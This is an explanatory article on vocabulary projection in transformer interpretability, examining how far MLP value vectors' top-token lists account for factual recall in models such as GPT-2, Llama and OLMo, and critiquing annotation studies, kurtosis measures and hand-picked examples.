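# How much of a language model's factual knowledge can be read from its MLP outputs as lists of tokens

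## How an MLP vector is read as a list of tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text "Beats Music is owned by", a good model puts most of its probability on "Apple". The model learned this fact in training and stores it somewhere in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer such networks, want to know where the fact is stored and whether a person can read it there.

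Vocabulary projection is a common technique that multiplies a vector from inside the network by the matrix the network uses at its end to turn its last internal vector into token scores. The product holds one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the ten to fifty highest-scoring tokens form the vector's top-token list. These lists can be surprisingly easy to interpret. For example, one vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list. Researchers apply the technique mainly to the MLP layers, where *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that GPT models store facts. How much of factual recall these lists account for depends on what the vectors do inside the network and on what "account for" means.

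### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, so at any point the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers, because it does no processing of its own.

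Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, applies a linear function to the vectors there, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes a new vector from the vector at that position and adds it back to the stream.

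The unembedding matrix comes after the last layer and has one row, e_w, for every token w. The dot product of e_w with the residual stream x is the token's logit, or raw score. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the final position only, so any information it computed about "Beats Music" while processing those two words must reach that position through attention.

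### The MLP output as a sum

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. The hidden units in the middle are its neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ from the first matrix and an output vector vᵢ from the second. If one writes the matrix product out neuron by neuron, the layer's output is

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … = Σ mᵢ vᵢ

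where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ) is the neuron's activation. (Some models also add a constant bias vector, as the version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows.) The vector vᵢ is the neuron's value vector. Training fixes it, and it is the same for every input. The number mᵢ is its coefficient, which changes with every input. The product mᵢvᵢ is a sub-update, one term of the sum.

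The key and value terminology goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which pointed out that the formula matches an older design, the neural key-value memory, except for a normalising step. The paper also conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the input and that the matching value represents the distribution of tokens that follow the pattern. The sum is algebra, so it holds for any network of this shape, including an untrained one with random weights. Whether a value vector encodes something about tokens is an empirical question about trained networks, and the answer could differ from neuron to neuron.

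Many current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one. In the SwiGLU version, used in Llama and OLMo, the neuron's coefficient is Swish(x·w_gate) × (x·w_in), where Swish is a smooth nonlinear function. This coefficient multiplies the neuron's value vector as in the older design (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025), so value vectors can be projected in the same way.

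How far the coefficient can go below zero depends on the type of neuron. With ReLU it is never negative, with GPT-2's GELU it can be slightly negative, and in a gated neuron it can take either sign at any size. A negative coefficient reverses the neuron's ranking of tokens. For this reason, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes both ends of the ranking. It treats the highest-scoring tokens as those the neuron promotes and the lowest-scoring as those it suppresses, which assumes a positive coefficient.

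### From a vector to a change in probability

The argument for reading value vectors through the unembedding matrix comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Take a residual stream x, add a single sub-update mv, and suppose that the unembedding matrix comes next. The logit of token w is then

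e_w·(x + mv) = e_w·x + e_w·mv

and after exponentiation the sum becomes a product:

p(w) = exp(e_w·x) × exp(e_w·mv) / Z

Z is the softmax sum, which is the same for every token, so the sub-update multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(e_w·mv).

The exponent is the product of a static score, e_w·v, and a coefficient, m. The static score can be computed from the weights without running the model. The coefficient is the same for every token, so a positive m scales the scores without reordering them. One top-token list therefore describes the neuron's push on every input where m is positive, but it doesn't show which inputs those are or how hard the neuron pushes on them.

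In their gloss on the formula, Geva and colleagues write that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative one decreases it. That is slightly too strong, because adding the sub-update changes Z as well. If F(w) is the factor exp(e_w·mv), the new probability is

p_new(w) = p_old(w) × F(w) / Σ p_old(u) F(u)

with the sum running over all tokens u. A token gains only if its factor beats the average factor, weighted by the current probabilities. One with a positive score can still lose ground to another with a higher score.

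### A model with two dimensions and four tokens

For example, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of "Apple", "Google", "piano" and "the". The prompt is "Beats Music is owned by". At the final position, the stream before the last MLP is x = (0, 1). The MLP has two neurons, with value vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and on this prompt their coefficients are m₁ = 2 and m₂ = −0.5. The MLP output is m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = (2, −0.5), and adding it to x gives (2, 0.5), the stream after the MLP. Each column of scores below is the projection of one of these vectors.

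| Token | e_w | v₁ | v₂ | MLP output | Stream before | Stream after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 23.7% | 93.9% |
| Google | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| piano | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 64.4% | 0.4% |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.7% | 1.0% |

The list for v₁ is Apple, Google, the, piano. The list for v₂ is piano, Apple, the, Google. Someone who had only the weights would probably label v₁ a technology-company neuron and v₂ a music neuron.

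The label for v₁ describes its effect on this prompt well. Its sub-update multiplies the unnormalised probability of "Apple" by exp(4), about 55, and that of "Google" by exp(2), about 7.4. If this were the only sub-update, the probability of "Google" would still fall from 3.2% to 1.8%, because the average factor is about 13. The label for v₂ is misleading because v₂ has a negative coefficient. Its list begins with "piano", but its sub-update multiplies the unnormalised probability of "piano" by 0.37 and that of "Google" by 1.65.

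### Three objects that researchers project

The table's columns also distinguish three objects that are easy to confuse because all three are multiplied by the same matrix.

A value vector is part of the model's weights, so its list of tokens is fixed. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, each with one value vector, for a total of 36,864. Projecting them all onto the vocabulary gives their lists without running the model on a prompt.

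A whole MLP output is specific to one prompt, layer and position. Because projection is linear, each token's score is the sum of its scores from all the layer's neurons, weighted by their coefficients. In a real model this sum has thousands of terms, and the highest-scoring token may not be at the top of any single neuron's list. Clear individual lists can also combine into an unclear one. Geva and colleagues found whole MLP outputs harder to interpret than single value vectors, after excluding stopwords and punctuation.

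The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and all the attention and MLP outputs so far. Projecting it onto the vocabulary is called the logit lens, and it estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If "Apple" ranks first in this projection, it may have come from an MLP, from attention, or from small contributions by several components.

### Two approximations

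The derivation above left out a step and skipped some layers. Both matter for how far to trust a list.

This reading leaves out layer normalisation. Before applying the unembedding matrix, most transformers subtract the mean of the residual stream's entries (some skip this), divide by a measure of the stream's overall size, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. One can in principle fold the subtraction and the weights into the neighbouring matrices, but not the division, because the divisor depends on the whole stream and so on every other component's output.

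To test whether leaving out layer normalisation changes the lists, Geva and colleagues projected every value vector in GPT-2 with and without it and compared the top 30 tokens. On average, the two lists shared 23 or 24 tokens, an overlap of 64.5% when measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in both lists. Random vectors gave an overlap of about zero. The gist of a list therefore seems to survive, though about a fifth of its entries change. The test is limited because it normalises each value vector by its own size, whereas the model divides by the size of the full residual stream.

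A projection score is better evidence of which tokens a vector promotes than of how strongly it promotes them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring how much an attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes to the logit of the correct next token. The first removes the head's output from the final stream and recomputes the logit with a new layer normalisation divisor. The second keeps the original divisor, as researchers usually do when they attribute logits to components. The fixed-divisor estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect, but the error was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. The error may well differ for MLP neurons, but it has the same cause, since removing any component changes the divisor for everything that remains.

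The skipped layers are a bigger problem. The derivation puts the unembedding matrix directly after the sub-update, which is true only in the last layer. For a neuron in layer 10 of 48, projection treats the value vector as if it reached the end unchanged and no layer in between used it. The additive stream partly supports this, since what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. But Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove information, by writing the negative of what they read. They also found that embeddings and unembeddings interact mostly with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A value vector that writes into those other dimensions may be important to a later layer even if its projection is close to noise, and it will still have a top-ten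 list of tokens, since every vector does.

In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the method's main limitation is its assumption that intermediate vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. They warn that this may hold less well inside MLP and attention layers than for the residual stream. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their layers with this problem in mind. In Llama 3.1 8B they used layers 18 and 22, in the middle-to-late range where the residual stream is best aligned with the unembedding matrix. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, they also considered the projection valid as early as layer 4. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes a corrected lens, reports that even on the residual stream, the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some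 models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

### The factual-recall task

To measure recall, researchers usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Beats Music, is owned by, Apple). The prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute as the next token. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives a typical prompt, "Paris is located in", which the model should complete with "France".

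Most of the prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test whether one can edit a fact inside a model. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true attribute with a false one to edit in, but a study of recall needs only the true one. The dataset has 20,391 subjects and only 749 different attributes, so many subjects share an answer. A value vector with "France" at the top of its list could therefore be used to recall hundreds of facts. The specific link between Paris and France must lie in whatever activates that vector's neuron when the prompt is about Paris, rather than in the vector itself.

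Two conventions affect the results on this task. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) kept only prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion). Their results therefore describe successful recall and don't cover facts that a model has stored but fails to produce. They also counted the first token of the answer as the attribute, even when it is only a fragment, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

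### What "accounts for recall" can mean

A vector can have a direct effect on the output scores, by going straight to the unembedding matrix, and an indirect effect, through later attention and MLP layers.

Vocabulary projection estimates the direct effect and nothing else. For a vector that an MLP adds at the subject's position, the direct effect on the answer is nil, since the model reads the answer from the final position, and such a vector need not resemble the answer's tokens at all. (In Meng and colleagues the term "indirect effect" has a related but broader sense. They add noise to the subject, restore one internal state to its clean value and record how much of the answer's probability returns, by whatever route.)

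The claim that token lists account for factual recall can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A claim about how much knowledge is readable can refer to the share of value vectors that have coherent token lists. A list is coherent if people or another language model can find a common theme among its top tokens. This test uses no prompts. A model might score highly because its neurons have coherent lists of pronouns and units of measurement, while its facts are stored in vectors whose lists have no clear theme.

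A claim about how much knowledge is readable can also be about the share of prompts whose answer can be read from an MLP update. In their 2023 study, Geva and colleagues project each layer's update at the final position onto the vocabulary and check whether its top token is the one the model predicts. They call a match an extraction event, and the extraction rate is the fraction of prompts with a match in at least one layer. This measure is closer to recall, but it excludes updates that rank the answer second and fully counts those that rank it first, even if the answer was already the top token in the residual stream before the update.

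The hardest claim to support is about how much of the causal effect passes through readable vectors. Testing it requires removing or altering the vectors and measuring how the answer changes. This is easy in the two-dimensional model. Without the sub-update from v₁, the probability of "Apple" drops from 93.9% to 27.6%, and without the one from v₂ it rises to 96.9%. The whole gain therefore comes through v₁, whose list happens to be clear. In a real model, the effect may involve thousands of neurons at several positions, and much of it may pass through later layers. A projection can help identify which of those vectors are readable, but only an intervention can show how much of the answer depends on them.

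## How many value vectors give coherent lists, and how examples are chosen

If a value vector stores what usually follows the pattern its neuron detects, its top token should often match the next word of the texts that activate the neuron. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* checked this for all 65,536 neurons of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, the researchers found the stretch of training text that produced the highest coefficient and compared the next word in the original sentence with the value vector's top token. For example, one neuron in layer 15 responds to "Comet served only briefly with the fleet, owing in large", and the top token of its value vector is "part".

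Matches like this were rare. The agreement rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose from layer 11 onward to a maximum of 3.5%. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 0.0004%, which assumes a uniform draw from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words. That baseline is too low, because word frequencies are very uneven. If "the" makes up 6% of running text, two words drawn independently from it are both "the" 0.36% of the time, about 900 times the uniform rate. The agreement rate would probably still exceed a fairer baseline, but by a much smaller margin than the paper's figures suggest.

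In another respect the test is too strict, because each neuron is checked against only one text and one token. A neuron whose list contains twenty drinks fails if the next word in the text is "lemonade" and the list begins with "coffee". The researchers also measured the rank of the true next word, which improved steadily toward the upper layers.

They also tried to pick out the predictive vectors automatically. They turned each projection into probabilities with softmax and took the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single word. Of these, 97 came from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token matched the continuation of at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. One match in 50 is a lenient standard, and in the paper's six examples, the share of texts that matched ranges from 4% to 92%. The three highest are "part", "line" and "each", as in "owing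 in large part", "ship of the line" and "resemble each". These neurons seem to complete set phrases, which helps predict text but is very different from storing a fact such as who owns Beats Music.

### What annotators found in 280 lists

A list can be coherent without predicting any particular next word, and someone has to judge its coherence. For their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues had graduate students in natural language processing judge the lists of ten randomly chosen value vectors from each layer of two models. This gave 120 vectors from the smallest GPT-2 and 160 from the Wikipedia model described above, which the paper calls WikiLM.

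For each vector, an annotator looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens, marked every pattern that at least four shared, and classified each one as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). WikiLM's vocabulary contains many names, so its annotators had a third class for those. They also got a short description of each word, taken from a dictionary or Wikipedia where one existed. Annotating a vector took 8.5 minutes on average, or about 40 hours for the sample. At that rate, annotating all 36,864 lists in the smallest GPT-2 would take more than 5,000 hours.

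The paper prints the full annotation of a vector in layer 6 of WikiLM, whose list includes "front", "ahead", "rear", "aft", "upstream" and "northbound". The annotator put 24 of the 30 words under positions and directions. "Hind" stayed unlabelled, perhaps because the description next to it was of a fish. The annotator also marked a naming pattern with only three members ("Name", "surname" and "name"), although the rules required four. Annotators can therefore both miss words that fit a pattern and mark patterns that don't qualify.

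The table shows the share of top-30 tokens that annotators assigned to some pattern.

| Projected vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, leaving out stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, counting stopwords and punctuation | 46% | 39.4% |

The 37% and 55% in the top row are the shares of tokens that were related, not the shares of value vectors that are interpretable. GPT-2 lists averaged 11 related tokens out of 30. Every list could have had 11 related tokens, or 37% of the lists could have been fully coherent and the rest noise. The share of GPT-2 value vectors with at least one pattern could therefore be anywhere from about 37% to 100%.

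These numbers also don't measure how many facts one can read. The paper's GPT-2 examples include a list of units and quantities ("kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds") and a list of relative pronouns ("which", "whose", "whom"), and each adds as much to the score as a list of Apple products would.

### How much better than random

The random vectors matter most for judging the rest of the study. Geva and colleagues drew ten of them from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real value vectors. Annotators found about 0.5 concepts per random vector, compared with 1.1 per value vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM. People who spend several minutes looking for a pattern in 30 words will sometimes find one. The sample is also small. Ten vectors give only 300 tokens, so a single chance pattern of nine tokens changes the baseline share of tokens that fit a pattern by three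 percentage points.

Value vectors compare better with random vectors when patterns are separated by kind. In WikiLM, annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, only names. In GPT-2, they assigned 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens to semantic concepts, against 4% for random vectors. The GPT-2 annotators had only two classes, so the other tokens they assigned to patterns must be syntactic, and these make up about 12% for both real and random vectors. GPT-2's value vectors thus seem to outdo random ones only in semantic patterns, which are the kind relevant to factual recall.

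Geva and colleagues projected ten whole MLP outputs per layer. These did worse than random vectors once stopwords and punctuation were excluded. In the last two layers of WikiLM, annotators matched fewer than 4% of the tokens to a concept, which the researchers attribute to a few extreme sub-updates that dominate the sum. They reasonably conclude that one should read the terms of the sum separately.

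Geva and colleagues argue that their figures underestimate how many concepts the vectors encode. The annotators saw tokens without context, and many tokens were rare words, homonyms or fragments. Some patterns also need special knowledge to spot, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", or negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that mostly occur in negative contexts. Annotators would mostly miss concepts in real vectors, since random vectors have no hidden concepts to miss, so the true gap between the two may well be larger than the measured one. Even a larger gap would only show that real vectors give more coherent lists, and an obscure pattern in a list doesn't have to be a fact.

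The difference between the two models is harder to interpret. WikiLM's tokens are whole words, while many of GPT-2's are fragments, and WikiLM's annotators also had descriptions and an extra class. Any of these differences could raise WikiLM's score, even if its vectors were no more coherent than GPT-2's.

Annotators assigned 40% to 70% of tokens to patterns in every layer of WikiLM, even the ten layers where the top token almost never matched the next word. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the vectors representing general concepts rather than specific next tokens. Their explanation fits both results, because a vector in layer 3 can promote a coherent group of words long before the model's prediction of the next word is final. In GPT-2 the range was wider, from 20% to 65%, but each layer's figure comes from only ten vectors.

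### Vocabulary kurtosis as an automatic measure

Nobody can annotate every neuron in a modern model by hand, so Avrahamy and colleagues use a statistic that a computer can calculate from the weights. Let z_w be the score that a vector's projection gives to token w, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the whole vocabulary. The vocabulary kurtosis is then

kurtosis = average over w of ((z_w − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

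Because of the fourth power, tokens far from the mean dominate the average. Subtracting 3 sets the value for a normal distribution to zero.

For example, suppose 50,000 tokens have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and then ten of them move to a score of 15. The kurtosis rises from 0 to about 9, although 99.98% of the scores haven't changed. A vector that strongly promotes ten drinks would have the same kurtosis as one that promotes ten unrelated tokens equally strongly, because kurtosis depends only on the scores. Ten tokens at −15 would also give this kurtosis, since the fourth power removes the sign.

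Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the median kurtosis of the value vectors in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, over 4 trillion tokens of training. It began near zero, as expected for random weights, rose sharply early in training, and then levelled off. It was highest in the middle layers, around 15 to 20, and in the final layers. Similarly, other model families had the strongest vocabulary structure in middle-to-late layers and those near the output.

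In OLMo-2, value vectors in the middle layers are among those that single out a few tokens most sharply, which is evidence against a blanket claim that middle-layer vectors are unreadable. The 2022 annotations also contradict that claim, since annotators found patterns at every depth. The agreement rates fit it better, at least for layers 5 to 10 of WikiLM, but they measure whether a vector predicts the next word, not whether it is readable. Because the results differ by model and measure, a claim about middle layers has to specify both.

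Kurtosis is only indirect evidence of coherence. A list can have a clear theme and a low kurtosis if the vector raises hundreds of related tokens a little. A high kurtosis can also come from glitch tokens, which the model hardly saw in training and whose rows in the unembedding matrix can have extreme lengths. When Avrahamy and colleagues searched for high-kurtosis directions to split neurons into separate concepts, the search kept converging on glitch tokens until they excluded those tokens.

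Glitch tokens also complicate the training curve. The unembedding matrix and the value vectors both change during training, so part of the rise could come from the matrix. Projecting random vectors through the matrix at each checkpoint would show how large that part is. The differences between layers are more reliable evidence, because all layers use the same matrix at each checkpoint.

### Examples picked by hand

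Much of the appeal of vocabulary projection comes from striking examples. The 2023 study of factual recall that introduced the extraction rate has an appendix with eight, each for a different subject. The researchers ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each subject and took the MLP neurons that contributed most to the subject's representation. For Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 has "violin", "opera", "composer" and "Symphony" among its top tokens. For United Launch Alliance, which launches spacecraft, a neuron in layer 1 has "jet", "aircraft", "rockets" and "aerospace".

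Most of these lists give the subject's general field rather than a specific attribute. The list for Mark Walters, an English footballer, has "midfielder" and "striker" but also "rebounds", "rushing" and "touchdowns", so it seems to be about ball games in general. The list for Beats Music, from neuron 5,488 in layer 20, comes closest to factual recall because it has "Apple" in third place, after "Technologies" and "Technology".

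According to the appendix, the researchers took the 100 neurons with the highest contribution in each of the first 20 layers, looked through their lists by hand, and found cases where a list fitted the subject. They did not report how often this happened. They noted that it is hard to quantify, either with annotators or automatically, and left it for future work. The table therefore shows only that such cases exist, but readers may well take it for a representative sample.

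The distinction matters because a search through many lists can find suitable ones by chance. Taking 100 neurons from each of 20 layers gives 2,000 lists for one subject. If 1% of lists looked related to a given subject by chance, a rate chosen only for illustration, a search would find about 20 suitable lists for every subject, even if the neurons the model used had nothing to do with the subject's meaning. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number would still be two, and the probability of finding at least one would be 86% if the lists were independent.

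No one has measured the real chance rate, but it surely depends on the subject. Broad themes with many words, such as sport, music and technology, would get more accidental matches than a narrow subject such as a particular grape variety.

These neurons do respond strongly to their subjects, so the eight examples are probably not coincidences. It would be odd if a model had an opera neuron and didn't use it for Bernstein. But finding one good list among 2,000 is weak evidence, because one would probably turn up even if the lists were unrelated to the subject. Comparing the number of good lists with the number for a mismatched subject would give much better evidence. If 60 of Bernstein's 2,000 lists were about music and only 20 of the ice hockey player Brett Hull's were, chance could hardly explain the difference.

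### Concept vectors

The strongest reply to the charge of cherry-picking comes from a study that searched two whole models and then intervened on what it found. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, were interested in unlearning, which means making a trained model forget a topic. To test whether knowledge had really gone from the weights, they needed value vectors that clearly encode one concept, which they call concept vectors. (The published version is *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025).)

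The researchers searched the chat version of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. Each has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 value vectors. Within each layer, they ranked the vectors by average score over the vocabulary and dropped 30%. GPT-4, instructed to be very strict, then read the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector and rated from 0 to 1 how much they concentrated on one specialised topic. The researchers reviewed the vectors that scored above 0.85 and kept those with a clear, specific concept. They used only middle and upper layers, because concepts in early layers tended to be general or grammatical. This left 130 vectors in Llama and 245 in OLMo. One vector in layer 20 of Llama has "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" among its top tokens.

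As a last filter, they added random noise to each vector, one at a time, and asked the model ten questions about the vector's concept and others about five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the model's answers about that vector's concept considerably more than its answers about the other concepts. This left 105 vectors in Llama, about one in 3,350 of its value vectors, and 180 in OLMo, about one in 1,960.

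Those fractions don't estimate how many neurons are interpretable. Hong and colleagues say their set isn't exhaustive, and their filters would reject a coherent list of pronouns or drinks. The initial ranking may also have removed good candidates. Hong and colleagues describe the average score as a sign of how strongly a vector promotes a specific concept, but a few extreme tokens hardly affect an average over the vocabulary. In the example, ten tokens with a score of 15 raise the mean by only 0.003.

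The pass rate of the last filter is more useful. Among vectors that had already qualified on their token lists alone, about 81% in Llama and 73% in OLMo had the predicted effect on the model's answers. For these selected vectors, at least, the list was a good guide to which questions the neuron matters for. This is stronger evidence than coherent lists alone, because the prediction could have failed.

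### What damaging a concept vector does

Hong and colleagues compared answers before and after the damage using BLEU, a word-overlap score that equals 1 when the two answers are identical. Noise alone substantially changed answers about the damaged concept but left answers about other concepts almost the same on average. In the paper's illustration, a model with a damaged Harry Potter vector names Jade McCarthy and Maggie Howell as Harry's best friends.

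For their main comparison, the researchers added the noise and then trained the damaged vector further to make texts about the concept less likely. BLEU on questions about the concept fell to 0.46 in Llama and 0.31 in OLMo, but BLEU on unrelated questions also fell, to 0.53 and 0.45, so much of the damage was general. The method did better on ten Llama concepts chosen for their small overlap. For these, the researchers could hold BLEU on the target concept to 0.05 or less, even with jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's restrictions), while keeping it at 0.7 to 0.8 on unrelated questions.

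BLEU compares the model's answer with the one it gave earlier, so a correct answer in new words scores low. A score of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost half of what it knew.

The size of the noise is a more serious problem. In Llama, the damaged vectors were on average 6.4 units away from the originals and had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with them. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so we can calculate from these two numbers that the original vectors were only about 1.2 units long. The noise was therefore more than five times as long as the original vectors. By the same calculation, it was about 50 times as long in OLMo.

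The intervention therefore both drowned out the concept's direction and made the neuron write a large random vector into the residual stream whenever it fired. A neuron that fires mainly on questions about Harry Potter would then disrupt answers about Harry Potter whatever its value vector had contained. Damaging another concept's vector doesn't rule this out, because that concept's neuron would hardly fire on these questions. So the experiment is better evidence that the neuron is active on the right topic than that its value vector stores the knowledge. Setting the vector to zero would separate the two effects, because it removes the stored direction without adding a random one.

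Hong and colleagues damaged vectors with clear lists, but even a perfect result would not show that readable vectors carry more of a model's knowledge than unreadable ones. Showing that would also require damaging neurons that are just as active on the same questions but have incoherent lists. If those neurons mattered equally, the clear lists would identify some of the neurons that store a concept without accounting for most of the storage. Hong and colleagues say that other parameters probably also encode the concept.

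In the unlearning experiments, fine-tuning Llama to forget a concept reduced BLEU on questions about it to between 0.12 and 0.25, but the top-200 lists of the concept vectors hardly changed, with an overlap of at least 98%. The neurons fired less strongly after fine-tuning. On ten concepts, the average coefficient fell from 2.50 to 2.14 with one method and to 1.42 with another. Two handcrafted jailbreak prompts raised it again, to around 3.1 and 2.1. A model can therefore stop giving an answer with almost no change in the list read from its weights.

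### How unusual the concept vectors are

These concept vectors have unusually high vocabulary kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues compared them with random neurons from the same layers and found that the median concept vector was at the 90th percentile in Llama 2 7B and the 95th in OLMo 7B. So a vector that people and GPT-4 both find coherent usually has a more sharply peaked projection than most neurons do, and results about concept vectors may not carry over to other neurons.

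The comparison doesn't show the reverse, that a peaked projection is usually coherent. The concept vectors in Llama come from layers 12 to 27, which contain 176,128 neurons. About 17,600 of those are above the 90th percentile for kurtosis, but only about 50 are known concept vectors. Many of the rest could have good lists that the strict filters rejected, lists about grammar, or lists of glitch tokens. Annotating a random sample of these high-kurtosis neurons and a sample from the low end would show how well kurtosis predicts coherence.

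### A coherent sample that misled

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how a coherent sample can lead to a wrong conclusion. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model, with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. They ran hundreds of thousands of sentences through the model and looked at the ten that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

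The researchers then annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%), but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences (14%). They counted about 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

The result for random directions is the most important one here because it shows that a clear pattern at the top of a ranking doesn't imply that the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be similar. The same could be true of tokens, since words with related meanings often have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. A random vector that happens to point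 towards "hockey" will also rank "NHL" highly. This may be why annotators found patterns in the random lists of the 2022 study.

Token lists nevertheless do better on this test than BERT's sentences did. Value vectors had more than twice as many related tokens as random vectors in both GPT-2 and WikiLM, whereas in BERT random directions did as well as neurons. Token lists also aren't biased by a dataset, because the vocabulary is fixed. Bias comes from choosing which lists to show, or which subjects to show them for.

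The two annotators in the BERT study disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 38% of the random sentence sets. On average, an annotator working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of all the random sets. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* used only one annotator per neuron to look for patterns in activating texts, and the annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron in a sample of 160. The paper didn't test its assumption that a pattern shared by three of 25 texts would be unlikely in a random draw, and the BERT results suggest that it should have.

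### What a fair example needs

To present an example fairly, researchers need to set a rule for choosing vectors before reading any lists, and report how many lists they read. "One of the 2,000 strongest neurons" and "the strongest neuron in layer 20" are very different claims, even if they lead to the same list. If the rule produces mostly unclear lists, researchers should show a few of them next to the clear one.

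The reader should also see lists made by projecting random vectors through the same unembedding matrix, without knowing which lists are random. A few hundred of these would be better than ten, which is easy if the reader is a language model. A language model needs the same blind comparison as a person, because it may be just as likely to find themes in noise.

An example used to support a claim about a particular prompt should include the neuron's coefficient on that prompt, because the token list doesn't show the coefficient's sign or size. Researchers can then set the sub-update to zero, measure how much the answer's probability changes, and compare that with the change from zeroing an equally large sub-update whose list is unclear.

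The last control is to change the subject. Neuron 5,488 in layer 20 has "Apple" near the top of its list and is among the strongest 100 in its layer for Beats Music. One could run the model on Spotify, a music service that Apple doesn't own. If the neuron is about as active for Spotify, its list probably describes consumer technology in general, and the link between Beats Music and Apple must be somewhere else.

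## What a top-token list leaves out of a single neuron

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts or promote several unrelated groups of tokens. A top-token list may therefore cover only part of a neuron's output even when the list is clear, and a list that looks unclear can contain several clear concepts mixed together.

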